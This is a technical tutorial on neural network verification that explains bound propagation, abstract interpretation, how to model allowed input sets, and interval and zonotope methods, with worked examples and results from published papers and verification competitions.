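# Bound propagation and abstract interpretation for neural network verification

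## What has to be proved, and what a bound can prove

Neural network verification aims to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a chosen set. Bound propagation is a family of methods that pass a description of the whole input set through the network, layer by layer, to compute a range guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce from that set. If everything in the range is acceptable, so is every output. The underlying theory is abstract interpretation, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s to analyse ordinary programs.

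### Networks and properties

A feed-forward network is a function built mainly from two kinds of layer. An affine layer turns a vector x into Wx + b, where training has fixed the weight matrix W and the bias vector b. An activation layer applies one nonlinear function to each component separately. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each component of a layer is called a neuron. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts with about the smallest possible case, max(0, 2x + 1), which is zero until x = −0.5 and then a straight line of slope 2. Larger ReLU networks are also piecewise linear, with many more pieces and kinks. The kinks make verification hard. If the only activation were the identity, verification would reduce to linear programming, as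 *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out.

In a classifier the last layer gives one score per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score.

Nobody can mathematically define recognising a cat, so nobody can prove that a network does that whole job correctly, but narrower properties can be proved. One of Albarghouthi's examples is that an aircraft collision-avoidance network should turn right when an intruder approaches from the left. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) expresses all such properties as a precondition φ, which is a set of inputs, and a postcondition ψ, which is a set of acceptable outputs. Verification means determining whether the network f maps every input in φ to an output in ψ, written f(φ) ⊆ ψ. Some properties are global, like the rule about the intruder.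 Others concern only the neighbourhood of one test input, and proving such a property there does not guarantee that it holds around another test input.

### Robustness as a minimisation

The local property that researchers study most is robustness. Take an image x₀ that the network correctly assigns to class t, and allow each pixel to change by at most ε. The allowed images form a box B around x₀. The network is robust on B if class t keeps the highest score everywhere in it. For each other class i, define the margin

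mᵢ(x) = fₜ(x) − fᵢ(x).

Class i cannot win while its margin is positive, so robustness comes down to one minimisation per rival class:

min { mᵢ(x) : x in B } > 0 for every i ≠ t.

To prove that mᵢ(x) is positive throughout B, we don't need its exact minimum, only a positive number L that is provably no greater than mᵢ(x) anywhere in B. The same method applies to problems far from image classification. For example, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) expresses stability conditions for neural controllers as F(x) > 0 for all x in a box, and proves them by finding a positive lower bound on F.

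It matters that the bound is on the difference of two scores. Singh and colleagues work with a small network whose inputs satisfy 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.6 and 0.1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.7, and whose two scores are

o₀ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5
o₁ = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1.

Over these inputs, o₀ ranges from 0.6 to 1.8 and o₁ from −0.8 to 1.6. Both ranges are exact, but they overlap, so comparing the lowest o₀ with the highest o₁ can't prove that o₀ is always larger. However, o₁ reaches 1.6 only at the input (0.6, 0.7), where o₀ is 1.8, and the margin o₀ − o₁ never falls below 0.2. Since the margin is a weighted sum of the scores, a program can append it to the network as one more affine layer and bound it directly.

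### Why a failed search is not a proof

The usual way to check a network is to run it on many inputs, but each run checks the property at only one input in the set. An adversarial attack is a more directed form of testing that follows the gradient to reduce a margin and restarts from many random points. If it finds an input with a margin of zero or less, the property is false and the search can stop. Otherwise, the smallest margin it found is an upper bound on the true minimum, whereas a proof needs a lower bound.

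Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, tested whether strong attacks can miss counterexamples that are known to exist. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify certain points inside the allowed box while resisting attack around them. They then attacked the networks with 1,000 random restarts of 5,000 gradient steps each and with AutoAttack, a suite that combines several attack strategies. That left 206 planted counterexamples that no attack had found. On two of the networks, the planted points lay an average of 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the nearest correctly classified input, inside boxes of radius 0.5 and 0.2, so the misclassified regions are very thin. Because the networks were deliberately trained to be deceptive, the experiment doesn't show how common such regions are in ordinary networks, but it does show that a failed attack doesn't prove a network is robust.

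Computing the exact answer instead takes exponential time in the worst case with every known algorithm, because deciding whether a ReLU network can reach a given set of outputs is NP-complete. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves this and shows that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output.

### Three verdicts

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network satisfies a property for every input in a given set. It can prove the property, refute it with a counterexample (an input in φ whose output lies outside ψ), or return "unknown".

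A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always settles the question given enough time. Neither is worth much alone. For example, a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. Most fast verifiers are sound and incomplete. They compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every value the network can reach and possibly others. The extra values may violate a property that the real ones satisfy, which analysts of ordinary software call a false alarm. For ReLU networks, splitting the input set into cases and bounding each one (branch-and-bound) can make an incomplete verifier complete, but this takes more time.

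The scoring rule of the field's annual competition reflects these priorities. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. The organisers generally did not know the right answers beforehand. When two tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to support it with a counterexample, which the organisers ran through the network to check. Anyone can check a refutation with a single run like this. A verdict of "proved" usually comes without evidence that is as easy to check, and a programming error can make the implementation of a sound method unsound. Zhou and colleagues found three established verifiers reporting proofs on boxes that contained planted counterexamples.

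### Abstract interpretation

The method for computing over-approximations comes from program analysis. No algorithm can decide correctness for every program, so an automatic tool has to give something up. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) supplied a general theory for analyses that give up exactness but remain sound, by replacing the set of states a program can reach with a simpler set that contains it. Astrée, an analyser of this type, checks avionics code for run-time errors and handles programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms, according to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021). Neural networks are in one respect easier to analyse than such programs, because they typically have no loops, but they have a very large number of nonlinear steps.

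An abstract element D is a finite description that a computer can store, such as a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. Its concretisation γ(D) is the set of vectors that fit the description. An abstract domain is a family of such descriptions, such as boxes, the tilted shapes called zonotopes, or restricted polyhedra. In a two-neuron example from Singh and colleagues, the only possible values are (0, 1) and (3, −9). The smallest box around them is [0, 3] × [−9, 1], which also contains points that never occur, such as (1, 0).

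The last part is the abstract transformer. For each layer fₖ the program needs an operation Tₖ that turns a description of the values entering the layer into a description of the values leaving it. Tₖ is sound if, for every abstract element D,

fₖ(γ(D)) ⊆ γ(Tₖ(D)).

The condition means that if a vector fits the description before the layer, the layer's output for that vector fits the description after it. For ReLU on a box, replacing the bounds l and u with max(0, l) and max(0, u) satisfies the condition because ReLU never decreases as its input grows.

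Soundness then passes from layer to layer. Write X₀ for the input set and Xₖ for the set of vectors the network can really produce after layer k. Start with an element D₀ that covers the inputs, so that X₀ ⊆ γ(D₀), and let Dₖ = Tₖ(Dₖ₋₁). If Dₖ₋₁ covers Xₖ₋₁, then

Xₖ = fₖ(Xₖ₋₁) ⊆ fₖ(γ(Dₖ₋₁)) ⊆ γ(Dₖ),

so Dₖ covers Xₖ. Repeating the step up to the last layer shows that the final element covers every reachable output, and if its concretisation lies inside ψ, the property holds. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, state this as a theorem and note that its converse fails: the final set may stick out of ψ although the real outputs do not. The practical benefit is that someone who wants to support a new kind of layer has one inclusion to prove, whatever the rest of the network looks like.

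However, the tightest bounds at each step can still give a loose bound on the final result. In an example from Yang and colleagues, x₁ and x₂ lie in [0, 1], and the program computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. The tightest possible intervals are [0, 2] for y₁ and [−1, 1] for y₂. Adding them gives [−1, 3] for z = y₁ + y₂. But z equals 2x₁, which lies in [0, 2], so the computed interval is twice as wide as necessary. This happens because the intervals for y₁ and y₂ do not represent their dependence on the same inputs.

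### Stable and unstable neurons

Most of the difficulty in a ReLU network gathers in a subset of its neurons. The preactivation bounds of a neuron are numbers l and u with l ≤ z ≤ u, where z is the value entering its activation function. They sort the neurons into three groups:

- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on. ReLU(z) = z over the whole input set, and a linear description of it is exact.
- If u ≤ 0, it is always off, and its output is the constant 0.
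- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. It may be on for some inputs and off for others, and no single linear formula fits.

In the two-score network above, x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.1, 1.3], so that neuron is stable, while x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.7, 0.5], so that neuron is unstable. The classification also depends on how tight the computed bounds are. If l and u are loose, they can straddle zero for a neuron that never switches, and the program then has to treat it as unstable. Yang and colleagues found that when the perturbation is small, a significant proportion of neurons stay on or stay off throughout the input set.

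Unstable neurons are also the reason exact answers take so much computation. Once we fix which neurons are on and which are off, the network is linear on the inputs that produce that pattern, and a linear program can decide the property there in polynomial time. But n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ patterns, and each may have to be checked. Sälzer and Lange use this observation in their proof, and deduce from it that the problem becomes tractable when the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit.

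### Two small networks

Two examples are small enough to go through every pattern by hand. Example A has one input:

f(x) = ReLU(2x + 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x), for x in [−1, 1].

The first neuron has preactivation bounds [−1.5, 2.5] and the second [−0.5, 1.5], so both are unstable. The first switches on at x = −0.25 and the second switches off at x = 0.5. These two points divide the input interval into three pieces.

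- From −1 to −0.25 only the second neuron is on. Here f(x) = 0.5 − x, which falls from 1.5 to 0.75.
- From −0.25 to 0.5 both are on, and f(x) = x + 1 rises from 0.75 to 1.5.
- From 0.5 to 1 only the first is on, and f(x) = 2x + 0.5 rises from 1.5 to 2.5.

The exact range is [0.75, 2.5]. The fourth pattern, with both neurons off, cannot occur because x would have to be both below −0.25 and above 0.5.

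Example B has two inputs:

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), for x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1].

Both preactivations range over [−2, 2], so both neurons are again unstable, but this time all four patterns occur. The output g is 2x₁ with both neurons on, x₁ + x₂ with only the first on, x₁ − x₂ with only the second on, and 0 with both off. In every case g stays between 0 and 2, and it takes every value in between as x₁ goes from 0 to 1 along the line x₂ = 0, so the exact range is [0, 2].

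Suppose a sound method returns the outer range [0, 4] for each network, as plain interval propagation does. The table lists some properties of the output and what we can conclude about each from that range.

| Property of the output | Example A | Example B | Verdict from [0, 4] |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0 | true | true | proved |
| below 5 | true | true | proved |
| below 3 | true | true | unknown |
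| below 2.2 | false (2.5 at x = 1) | true | unknown |
| above 0 | true (minimum 0.75) | false (0 at x₁ = −1, x₂ = 0) | unknown |

The last row is especially relevant if the output is a margin. Both networks get the same bound, [0, 4], and the same result, "unknown". The property is true for Example A, and a tighter lower bound would prove it. For Example B the property is false and the lower end of the bound is already exact, so tightening can't help and a counterexample is needed. The range alone doesn't show which case applies. An outer range can refute a property by itself only when no value in the range satisfies the property. For example, "the output is above 4" fails for both networks at every input.

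The upper bound of 4 is loose in both examples because it is the sum of two values that no single input can produce together. In Example A, the first neuron's maximum of 2.5 occurs at x = 1, and the second neuron's maximum of 1.5 occurs at x = −1. In Example B, one value of 2 requires x₂ = 1 and the other requires x₂ = −1.

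## Describing the allowed inputs as a set

A verifier needs the precondition φ as a set that a program can compute with. The claim behind it is usually less precise, such as that small changes to the image or slight movements of the camera do not matter. Turning that claim into a set is a modelling decision, and a proof covers only the inputs in the set, which may differ from those the claim was meant to cover.

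### Boxes and norm balls

The simplest set is a box, which gives each input its own lower and upper limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes some boxes that let one pixel of a photograph vary, others that let all 150,528 input values vary, and others that cover a bounded region of a control system's states.

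A norm ball limits the overall size of the change to an input x₀. It contains every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, where ‖·‖ is usually the ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so its ball is a box with equal sides. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean distance. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

Linear functions have an exact minimum over any of these balls:

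min { a·x + b : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε } = a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖\*.

Here ‖·‖\* is the dual norm. The dual of ℓp is ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ∞ and ℓ1 are duals of each other and ℓ2 is its own dual. The formula holds because, by Hölder's inequality, a change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε cannot lower a·x by more than ε‖a‖\*, and some δ in the ball lowers it by exactly that amount. For the ℓ∞ ball, the worst δ moves every input by ε against the sign of its weight. If the box has a different half-width rᵢ for each input, Σ|aᵢ|rᵢ replaces ε‖a‖\*.

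Suppose a margin is linear with weights (3, −4), equals 1 at x₀, and ε is 0.15. Its minimum is 1 − 0.15 × 7 = −0.05 over the ℓ∞ ball, 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.25 over the ℓ2 ball, and 1 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.4 over the ℓ1 ball. The network therefore passes on the ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls but fails on the ℓ∞ ball with the same ε.

Real margins aren't linear, but many verifiers bound them from below by a linear function of the inputs, and the formula then gives that function's minimum over the allowed inputs. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) derives output bounds for ℓp balls this way, using a method called CROWN. With 784 inputs, enclosing a Euclidean ball in a box first can multiply the subtracted term by up to √784 = 28, which is one reason to treat Euclidean balls directly, as some semidefinite relaxations do.

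### Many pixels, few parameters

Norm balls describe noise, where each pixel may change independently. Rotating, shifting or brightening an image changes thousands of pixels together, and one or two parameters determine the change.

When a bright spot slides from the left pixel of a two-pixel image to the right one, the pixel values after a shift of t are (1 − t, t), with t in [0, 1]. Each pixel ranges over [0, 1], so the smallest box containing all these images is the whole unit square, and the sum of the pixels over that box ranges from 0 to 2. If the verifier instead stores each pixel as a linear function of t, it computes the sum as (1 − t) + t = 1.

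A better verifier cannot correct the error introduced by using the box as the input set. Suppose the two pixels are the inputs to Example B, g = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For the sliding spot, g = 1 + ReLU(1 − 2t), which lies in [1, 2]. Over the unit square, the exact range of g is [0, 2], with the value 0 at the all-black image (0, 0). The property "g is above 0.5" is therefore true for every image that the slide can produce but false on the box. A complete verifier working on the box would return a counterexample that is valid for the box but that the slide cannot produce.

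Real geometric changes have the same structure with more complicated curves. For each pixel of the transformed image, a program finds the point of the original image that lands there, blends the four surrounding pixel values (bilinear interpolation), multiplies the result by a contrast factor α and adds a brightness offset β. With the geometry fixed, the result is linear in α and β, but it is far from linear in a rotation angle. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of one pixel in a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 images. The pixel's value is 0.98 after a rotation of 0.1 radians and 0.44 after 0.7 radians. Any ℓ∞ ball containing both images has a radius of at least 0.27, which also lets every other pixel vary independently by that much.

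Running the network on a grid of angles proves nothing about the angles in between. But there are only finitely many whole-pixel shifts, so Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019, *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*) run the network on every shifted image. This takes about half a second on their MNIST networks.

### Putting the transformation inside the network

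For continuous changes, Mohapatra and colleagues' tool Semantify-NN writes the transformation as extra layers in front of the classifier. The transformation's parameters become the inputs, and the set is again a small box or ball. Brightness and contrast are easy to encode. Changing brightness by b and contrast by c turns a fixed pixel x into z = (1 + c)x + b. Clipping z to [0, 1] is the same as computing ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), so the new network has two inputs, b and c, and some extra ReLU neurons.

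The gain over pixel boxes is large. Mohapatra and colleagues tested hue shifts, measured on a colour wheel scaled from 0 to 6, on a network for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). When they gave each pixel its own interval, they certified an average shift of 0.028. The extra layers raised this to 0.347, and splitting the hue range into parts raised it to 0.974. A grid search for attacks succeeded at 1.456 on average, so the true average limit lies between 0.974 and 1.456.

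Rotation was much harder to certify. On one convolutional MNIST network, the extra layers alone certified an average of 0.17°. The researchers then split the range into half-degree intervals and each interval into 100 parts. They computed preactivation bounds for every part, merged the bounds, and used one shared relaxation for the whole interval. This certified 43.3°, close to the 48.0° at which the grid search found errors.

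### Bounding the whole transformation at once

With rotation layers, every sine, product and interpolation gets its own relaxation, and the errors accumulate. DeepG, the method of Balunović and colleagues, instead treats the entire computation from parameters to pixel value as one function and looks for one lower and one upper linear bound on it.

It first samples the curve, which for the MNIST pixel above gives the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 at the angles 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. A linear program then finds the line 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the angle. This line has the smallest average gap to the five points of any line that stays below them all. It is not yet guaranteed to stay below the curve between the samples.

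DeepG therefore bounds the worst violation, the maximum of 1.07 − 0.90φ minus the true pixel value over all angles from 0 to π/4. This function is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it is never steeper than some limit L. On an interval of width w, its value is therefore at most its midpoint value plus Lw/2. DeepG repeatedly splits the interval where this sum is largest until the remaining uncertainty is below a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.02, it finds a violation of 0.08, lowers the line by 0.08 + 0.02, and obtains the sound bound 0.97 − 0.90φ. It computes the upper bound in the same way. Both bounds are sound even if the samples are poor, though they may be loose.

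The verifier then receives linear bounds for all pixels in terms of the same φ, which preserves much of the dependence between pixels. Balunović and colleagues compared DeepG with linear bounds they designed for each operation separately. For MNIST translations of up to a quarter of a pixel, DeepG certified 90% of images, the separate bounds certified 14%, and intervals certified none.

Two later methods modify this design. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses several lines on each side, so the pixel must lie above the maximum of the lower lines and below the minimum of the upper ones. The set stays convex, and the same kind of Lipschitz search makes it sound. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) keeps DeepG's single lines but computes them faster. The best line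 must touch at least one sample, since otherwise it could move closer, so the program tries each sample in turn and calculates the slope with a formula. A fixed grid replaces the repeated splitting, and a graphics processor handles all pixels in parallel.

All three groups report results for MNIST rotations between −30° and 30°. The percentages refer to images the network classifies correctly before rotation, and "pieces" is the number of parts the range was cut into.

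| Pixel bounds | Source | Verifier | Pieces | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Balunović and colleagues | DeepPoly (linear bounds) | 10 | 7.1% |
| Linear | Balunović and colleagues | DeepPoly | 10 | 87.8% |
| Linear | Batten and colleagues | Venus (mixed-integer programming) | 10 | 90.8% |
| Piecewise linear | Batten and colleagues | Venus | 10 | 92.9% |
| Linear | Cohen and colleagues | CROWN or a variant | 10 | 87.8% |
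| Linear | Cohen and colleagues | CROWN or a variant | 60 | 100% |

Replacing interval bounds with linear bounds matters most. More than half of the later gain from 87.8% to 92.9% comes from the stronger verifier, which also uses extra limits on the pixel values. On CIFAR-10, with small rotations and shears combined, Batten and colleagues reached 66.0%, compared with DeepG's 54.2%, but linear bounds with their verifier reached 65.0%. The piecewise shape helps more when one set has to cover the whole range. With the same verifier, it raised the certified share from 20% to 48% on a convolutional MNIST network with rotations of up to 10° and no splitting.

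Finer splitting beat both improvements in the MNIST test. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.40 seconds per image for 60 pieces, while DeepG, which ran on an ordinary processor, took 211 seconds with the same pieces. Splitting takes little compute here because rotation has one parameter. Splitting each of five parameters into ten pieces would create 100,000 verification problems.

These verifiers cannot avoid some splitting, however good the pixel bounds are. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when a linear-relaxation verifier certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies their convex hull, which includes every weighted average of them. The average of an upright bar and a horizontal bar is a faint cross, which is not a rotated bar. Over a wide enough range, the hull can contain images of another class, and a single pass cannot succeed if the network classifies those images correctly.

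### Camera motion and learned changes

A formula applied to the original pixels cannot reproduce the effect of moving a camera, because nearby objects shift more than distant ones. The MetaRoom benchmark in the 2026 competition projects a dense three-dimensional point cloud of indoor scenes into images from slightly different camera positions. The networks sort these images into 20 classes. According to Ladner and colleagues, typical limits on the camera's movement are 10⁻⁵ metres along one axis or 0.00025° of rotation about another.

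The benchmark records the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement, so a one-parameter motion becomes a box in 5,376 dimensions. As with the sliding spot, the box ignores how the pixels change together, so a failure to verify a larger movement might be due to the box. The certified movements are also tiny. A range of ±10⁻⁵ metres is 0.02 millimetres wide, so covering one millimetre of travel would take 50 such boxes.

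For snow or fog there is no geometric model to start from. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, train a generative network G to produce changed versions of an image x from a short vector z, called a latent code. Their input set is

S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ },

where μ and σ are further networks that give the centre and scale of the codes for that image. If f is the classifier, the verifier works on G followed by f, and the set is an ordinary norm ball in z. The competition's distribution-shift benchmark has this design. It joins a generator trained on sheared digits to an MNIST classifier and poses 72 problems, each with a fixed image and a ball of latent codes around the average shear for that image.

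Other researchers describe the set with a line segment of codes. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) takes the segment between the codes of two outputs that share attributes and bounds how much of the segment generates outputs with those same attributes. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) first adjusts the generator so that each attribute changes continuously along its own direction. A segment can then describe a change in one attribute while the others stay fixed.

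A pixel box around a snowy image would contain mostly noise, while a good generator produces mostly plausible pictures. But the guarantee depends on the generator, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest inspecting each counterexample, because an unrecognisable image points to a fault in the generator and a clear one to a fault in the classifier. This check is unavailable when a proof succeeds, because there is no counterexample to inspect. According to the theory they cite, a real changed image probably lies close to some generated one if training went well enough, but it can still fall outside the certified set.

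### Too many inputs, or too few

These cases show two errors. Including meaningless inputs, such as the all-black image in the two-pixel example, makes true claims harder or impossible to prove, but any proof still covers the inputs that matter. Omitting relevant inputs is more dangerous because the intended claim may be false even though the proof is valid, and the verifier reports nothing unusual.

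Allowed inputs are hard to describe as a set when the input is text. A sentence classifier typically works on an embedding, a vector that another network computes from the sentence. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) notes that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified set correspond to any sentence. It calls the mismatch between regions of vectors and the meanings of sentences the embedding gap. A small ball around a known sentence's vector is easy to verify but contains few new sentences, and enlarging it to include more makes verification harder.

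Casadio and colleagues therefore build each set by generating variants of a sentence with similar meaning. They embed the variants and enclose the vectors in a box, sometimes rotated to fit the points more closely. The convex hull would fit best but takes too much computation in high dimensions. These boxes were easier to verify than balls and captured unseen variants better, partly because of their size and partly because of their shape. A related construction for language models puts a hull around the embeddings of a word's synonyms.

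The safeNLP benchmark uses the unrotated version. One of its two small classifiers recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical queries. For each relevant sentence, the designers altered characters and words and had a language model rephrase the whole sentence. They then took the smallest box containing the resulting 30-dimensional embeddings. The 2026 competition used 1,080 such problems, and in each the verifier must prove that the classifier assigns the relevant class to every point in the box.

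A set of sentence embeddings that is too large can block a proof, and it can also include sentences with a different meaning. In one of Casadio and colleagues' examples, a user says they like chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is one. A language model rephrased this as a question about whether one enjoys conversation, which no longer asks if the chatbot is human. If that sentence's embedding falls inside the box, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier gets it wrong. The researchers check for this by looking for sentences of the opposite class inside the verified sets. To check whether the sets leave out sentences they should include, they generate new variants of the original sentences and count how many fall inside.

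## Forward passes with intervals and zonotopes

Interval bound propagation, the simplest way to carry a set of inputs through a network, computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. It takes little more computation than running the network, but its bounds are often loose because it does not track how neurons vary together. Zonotopes track part of this dependence, but the computation they need grows faster with depth.

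### Intervals

Write the box entering an affine layer as a vector of centres c and a vector of radii r, so that neuron i lies in [cᵢ − rᵢ, cᵢ + rᵢ]. The layer Wx + b turns it into the box with

c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The centre passes through the layer like an ordinary input. The radius needs absolute values because a negative weight flips an interval without making it narrower. ReLU then acts on the endpoints, turning [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

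In Example A, the input has centre 0 and radius 1. The two hidden neurons have weights 2 and −1 and biases of 0.5, so both have centre 0.5, and their radii are 2 and 1. Their preactivation bounds are therefore [−1.5, 2.5] and [−0.5, 1.5]. ReLU turns these into [0, 2.5] and [0, 1.5], and their sum is [0, 4]. In Example B, both hidden neurons have centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2. ReLU turns each neuron's bounds from [−2, 2] into [0, 2], and the sum is again [0, 4].

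Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, note that the centre-radius form needs two matrix multiplications per affine layer, compared with four when working with the endpoints directly. Computing the bounds takes about as long as two ordinary forward passes. The bounds can be quite loose on an arbitrary network, but training can produce networks on which they are tight.

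### The dependency problem

In both examples the error enters only at the final addition, which combines values that no single input produces together. This dependency problem arises because interval arithmetic treats quantities that depend on the same variable as if they could vary independently. For x in [0, 1], it computes x − x as [−1, 1].

For two consecutive affine layers, we can calculate exactly how much precision interval propagation loses. Together the layers have the weight matrix W₂W₁, so the true radius is |W₂W₁|r. Going layer by layer gives |W₂||W₁|r, which is never smaller, because positive and negative products can cancel in W₂W₁ but not in |W₂||W₁|. In the earlier example with y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂ and z = y₁ + y₂, W₂W₁ is (2, 0) and |W₂||W₁| is (2, 2), which is why the interval for z came out twice as wide as necessary.

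Two affine steps do follow each other at the end of a network, where the property comes after the last layer. A margin is a weighted sum v·y of the scores y = Wx + b. Gowal and colleagues therefore multiply out

v·y = (Wᵀv)·x + v·b

and bound the right-hand side in one step. Take the two-score network from the first section, whose hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) have the intervals [0.1, 1.3] and [0, 0.5]. Bounding the scores separately gives o₀ ≥ 0.6 and o₁ ≤ 1.6, so the margin is only known to be at least −1. After merging, the margin is −h₁ + 2h₂ + 1.5, which is at least −1.3 + 0 + 1.5 = 0.2. This is the exact minimum, and plain intervals have proved the property. The trick needs almost no extra computation, but it doesn't help with earlier layers, because a ReLU stands between each pair of them.

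### Zonotopes

Affine arithmetic keeps track of shared variables. It represents each neuron by a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms,

x̂ = α₀ + α₁ε₁ + … + αₚεₚ, with every εᵢ in [−1, 1],

and different neurons can use the same noise terms. The set of vectors that a list of such forms can produce is a zonotope,

{ c + Gε : ε in [−1, 1]ᵖ }.

The columns of G are the zonotope's generators. In the plane, a zonotope is a polygon symmetric about its centre. A box is the special case in which each noise term appears in only one coordinate. The form above, which describes a single neuron, ranges from α₀ − Σ|αᵢ| to α₀ + Σ|αᵢ|.

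An affine layer turns the pair (c, G) into (Wc + b, WG). This is exact, since W(c + Gε) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)ε for every ε. With x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, the earlier example gives y₁ = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ and y₂ = 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂. When they are added, ε₂ cancels and leaves 1 + ε₁, which has the correct range [0, 2].

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) compares boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra on the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, the zonotope it uses contains seven, and a polyhedron contains five. The paper then applies a layer whose first output is 2x₁ − x₂, which is never below −1 on the four points. The lowest output is −3 over the box and −2 over the zonotope, so the zonotope is tight enough to prove that the output is at least −2, but the box isn't.

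### ReLU by splitting and joining

Applying ReLU to a zonotope generally produces a set that is not a zonotope. AI2, Gehr and colleagues' analyser, handles ReLU one neuron at a time. It cuts the zonotope into the part where the neuron's value is non-negative and the part where it is negative, sets the value to zero in the second part, and encloses both parts in a single new zonotope, an operation called a join. Both the cut and the join lose precision, because a zonotope cut by a plane is not usually a zonotope and AI2 has to enlarge each part before joining them. AI2 can postpone some joins by carrying a set of up to N zonotopes. When there are more than N, it joins two whose bounding boxes have nearby centres.

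Gehr and colleagues tested ten images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They allowed every pixel with a brightness of at least 1 − δ to become brighter, independently of the others, and used six values of δ from 0.001 to 0.085. This gave 60 properties per dataset. On fully connected networks with nine layers of 200 neurons, AI2 proved the following numbers of them:

| Domain | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
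| Box | 11 | 25 |
| One zonotope | 43 | 35 |

On MNIST, boxes proved 11 of the 60 properties and zonotopes proved 43. Ten images are a small sample, but the gap is too wide to depend on a few of them. Carrying up to 64 zonotopes added only two more proofs, for a total of 45. General polyhedra took several days even on the smallest networks. Reluplex, a complete verifier from 2017, proved none of the 60 properties on the same network with an hour for each, although it found counterexamples to some. AI2 also handled convolutional networks, which Reluplex didn't support, with up to 53,000 neurons.

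A line segment is a zonotope with a single noise term. Gehr and colleagues used this to compare defences against attack. For 20 images, they took the direction in which a gradient attack moves the image and searched for the longest segment that AI2 could prove safe. The average length was 0.026 for an ordinary MNIST network and 0.209 for the same network trained against a multi-step attack. Two other defences averaged 0.031 and 0.042. These lengths are lower bounds on the true safe distances, so part of the difference might reflect how easy each network is to analyse.

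### One noise term per unstable neuron

*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) replaced the splitting and joining with a formula. Its verifier, DeepZ, handles stable neurons exactly. For an unstable neuron, it encloses the graph of ReLU over [l, u] in a strip between two parallel lines.

Let the lines have slope λ, between 0 and 1. The gap ReLU(x) − λx equals −λx to the left of zero and (1 − λ)x to the right. Its smallest value is 0, at x = 0, and its largest is either −λl, at the left end, or (1 − λ)u, at the right end. The height of the strip is the larger of these two numbers. As λ rises, the first grows and the second shrinks, so the strip is thinnest where they are equal:

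−λl = (1 − λ)u, which gives λ = u/(u − l).

The height is then −ul/(u − l). Writing μ for half of it, the output of the neuron is

ŷ = λx̂ + μ + με_new, with μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

The new noise term ε_new represents the position within the strip. Since the width u − l is fixed, the thinnest strip also has the smallest area, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues state the result in terms of area. The step changes only this neuron's form, so a program can process a layer's neurons in parallel. The time per neuron is proportional to the number of noise terms.

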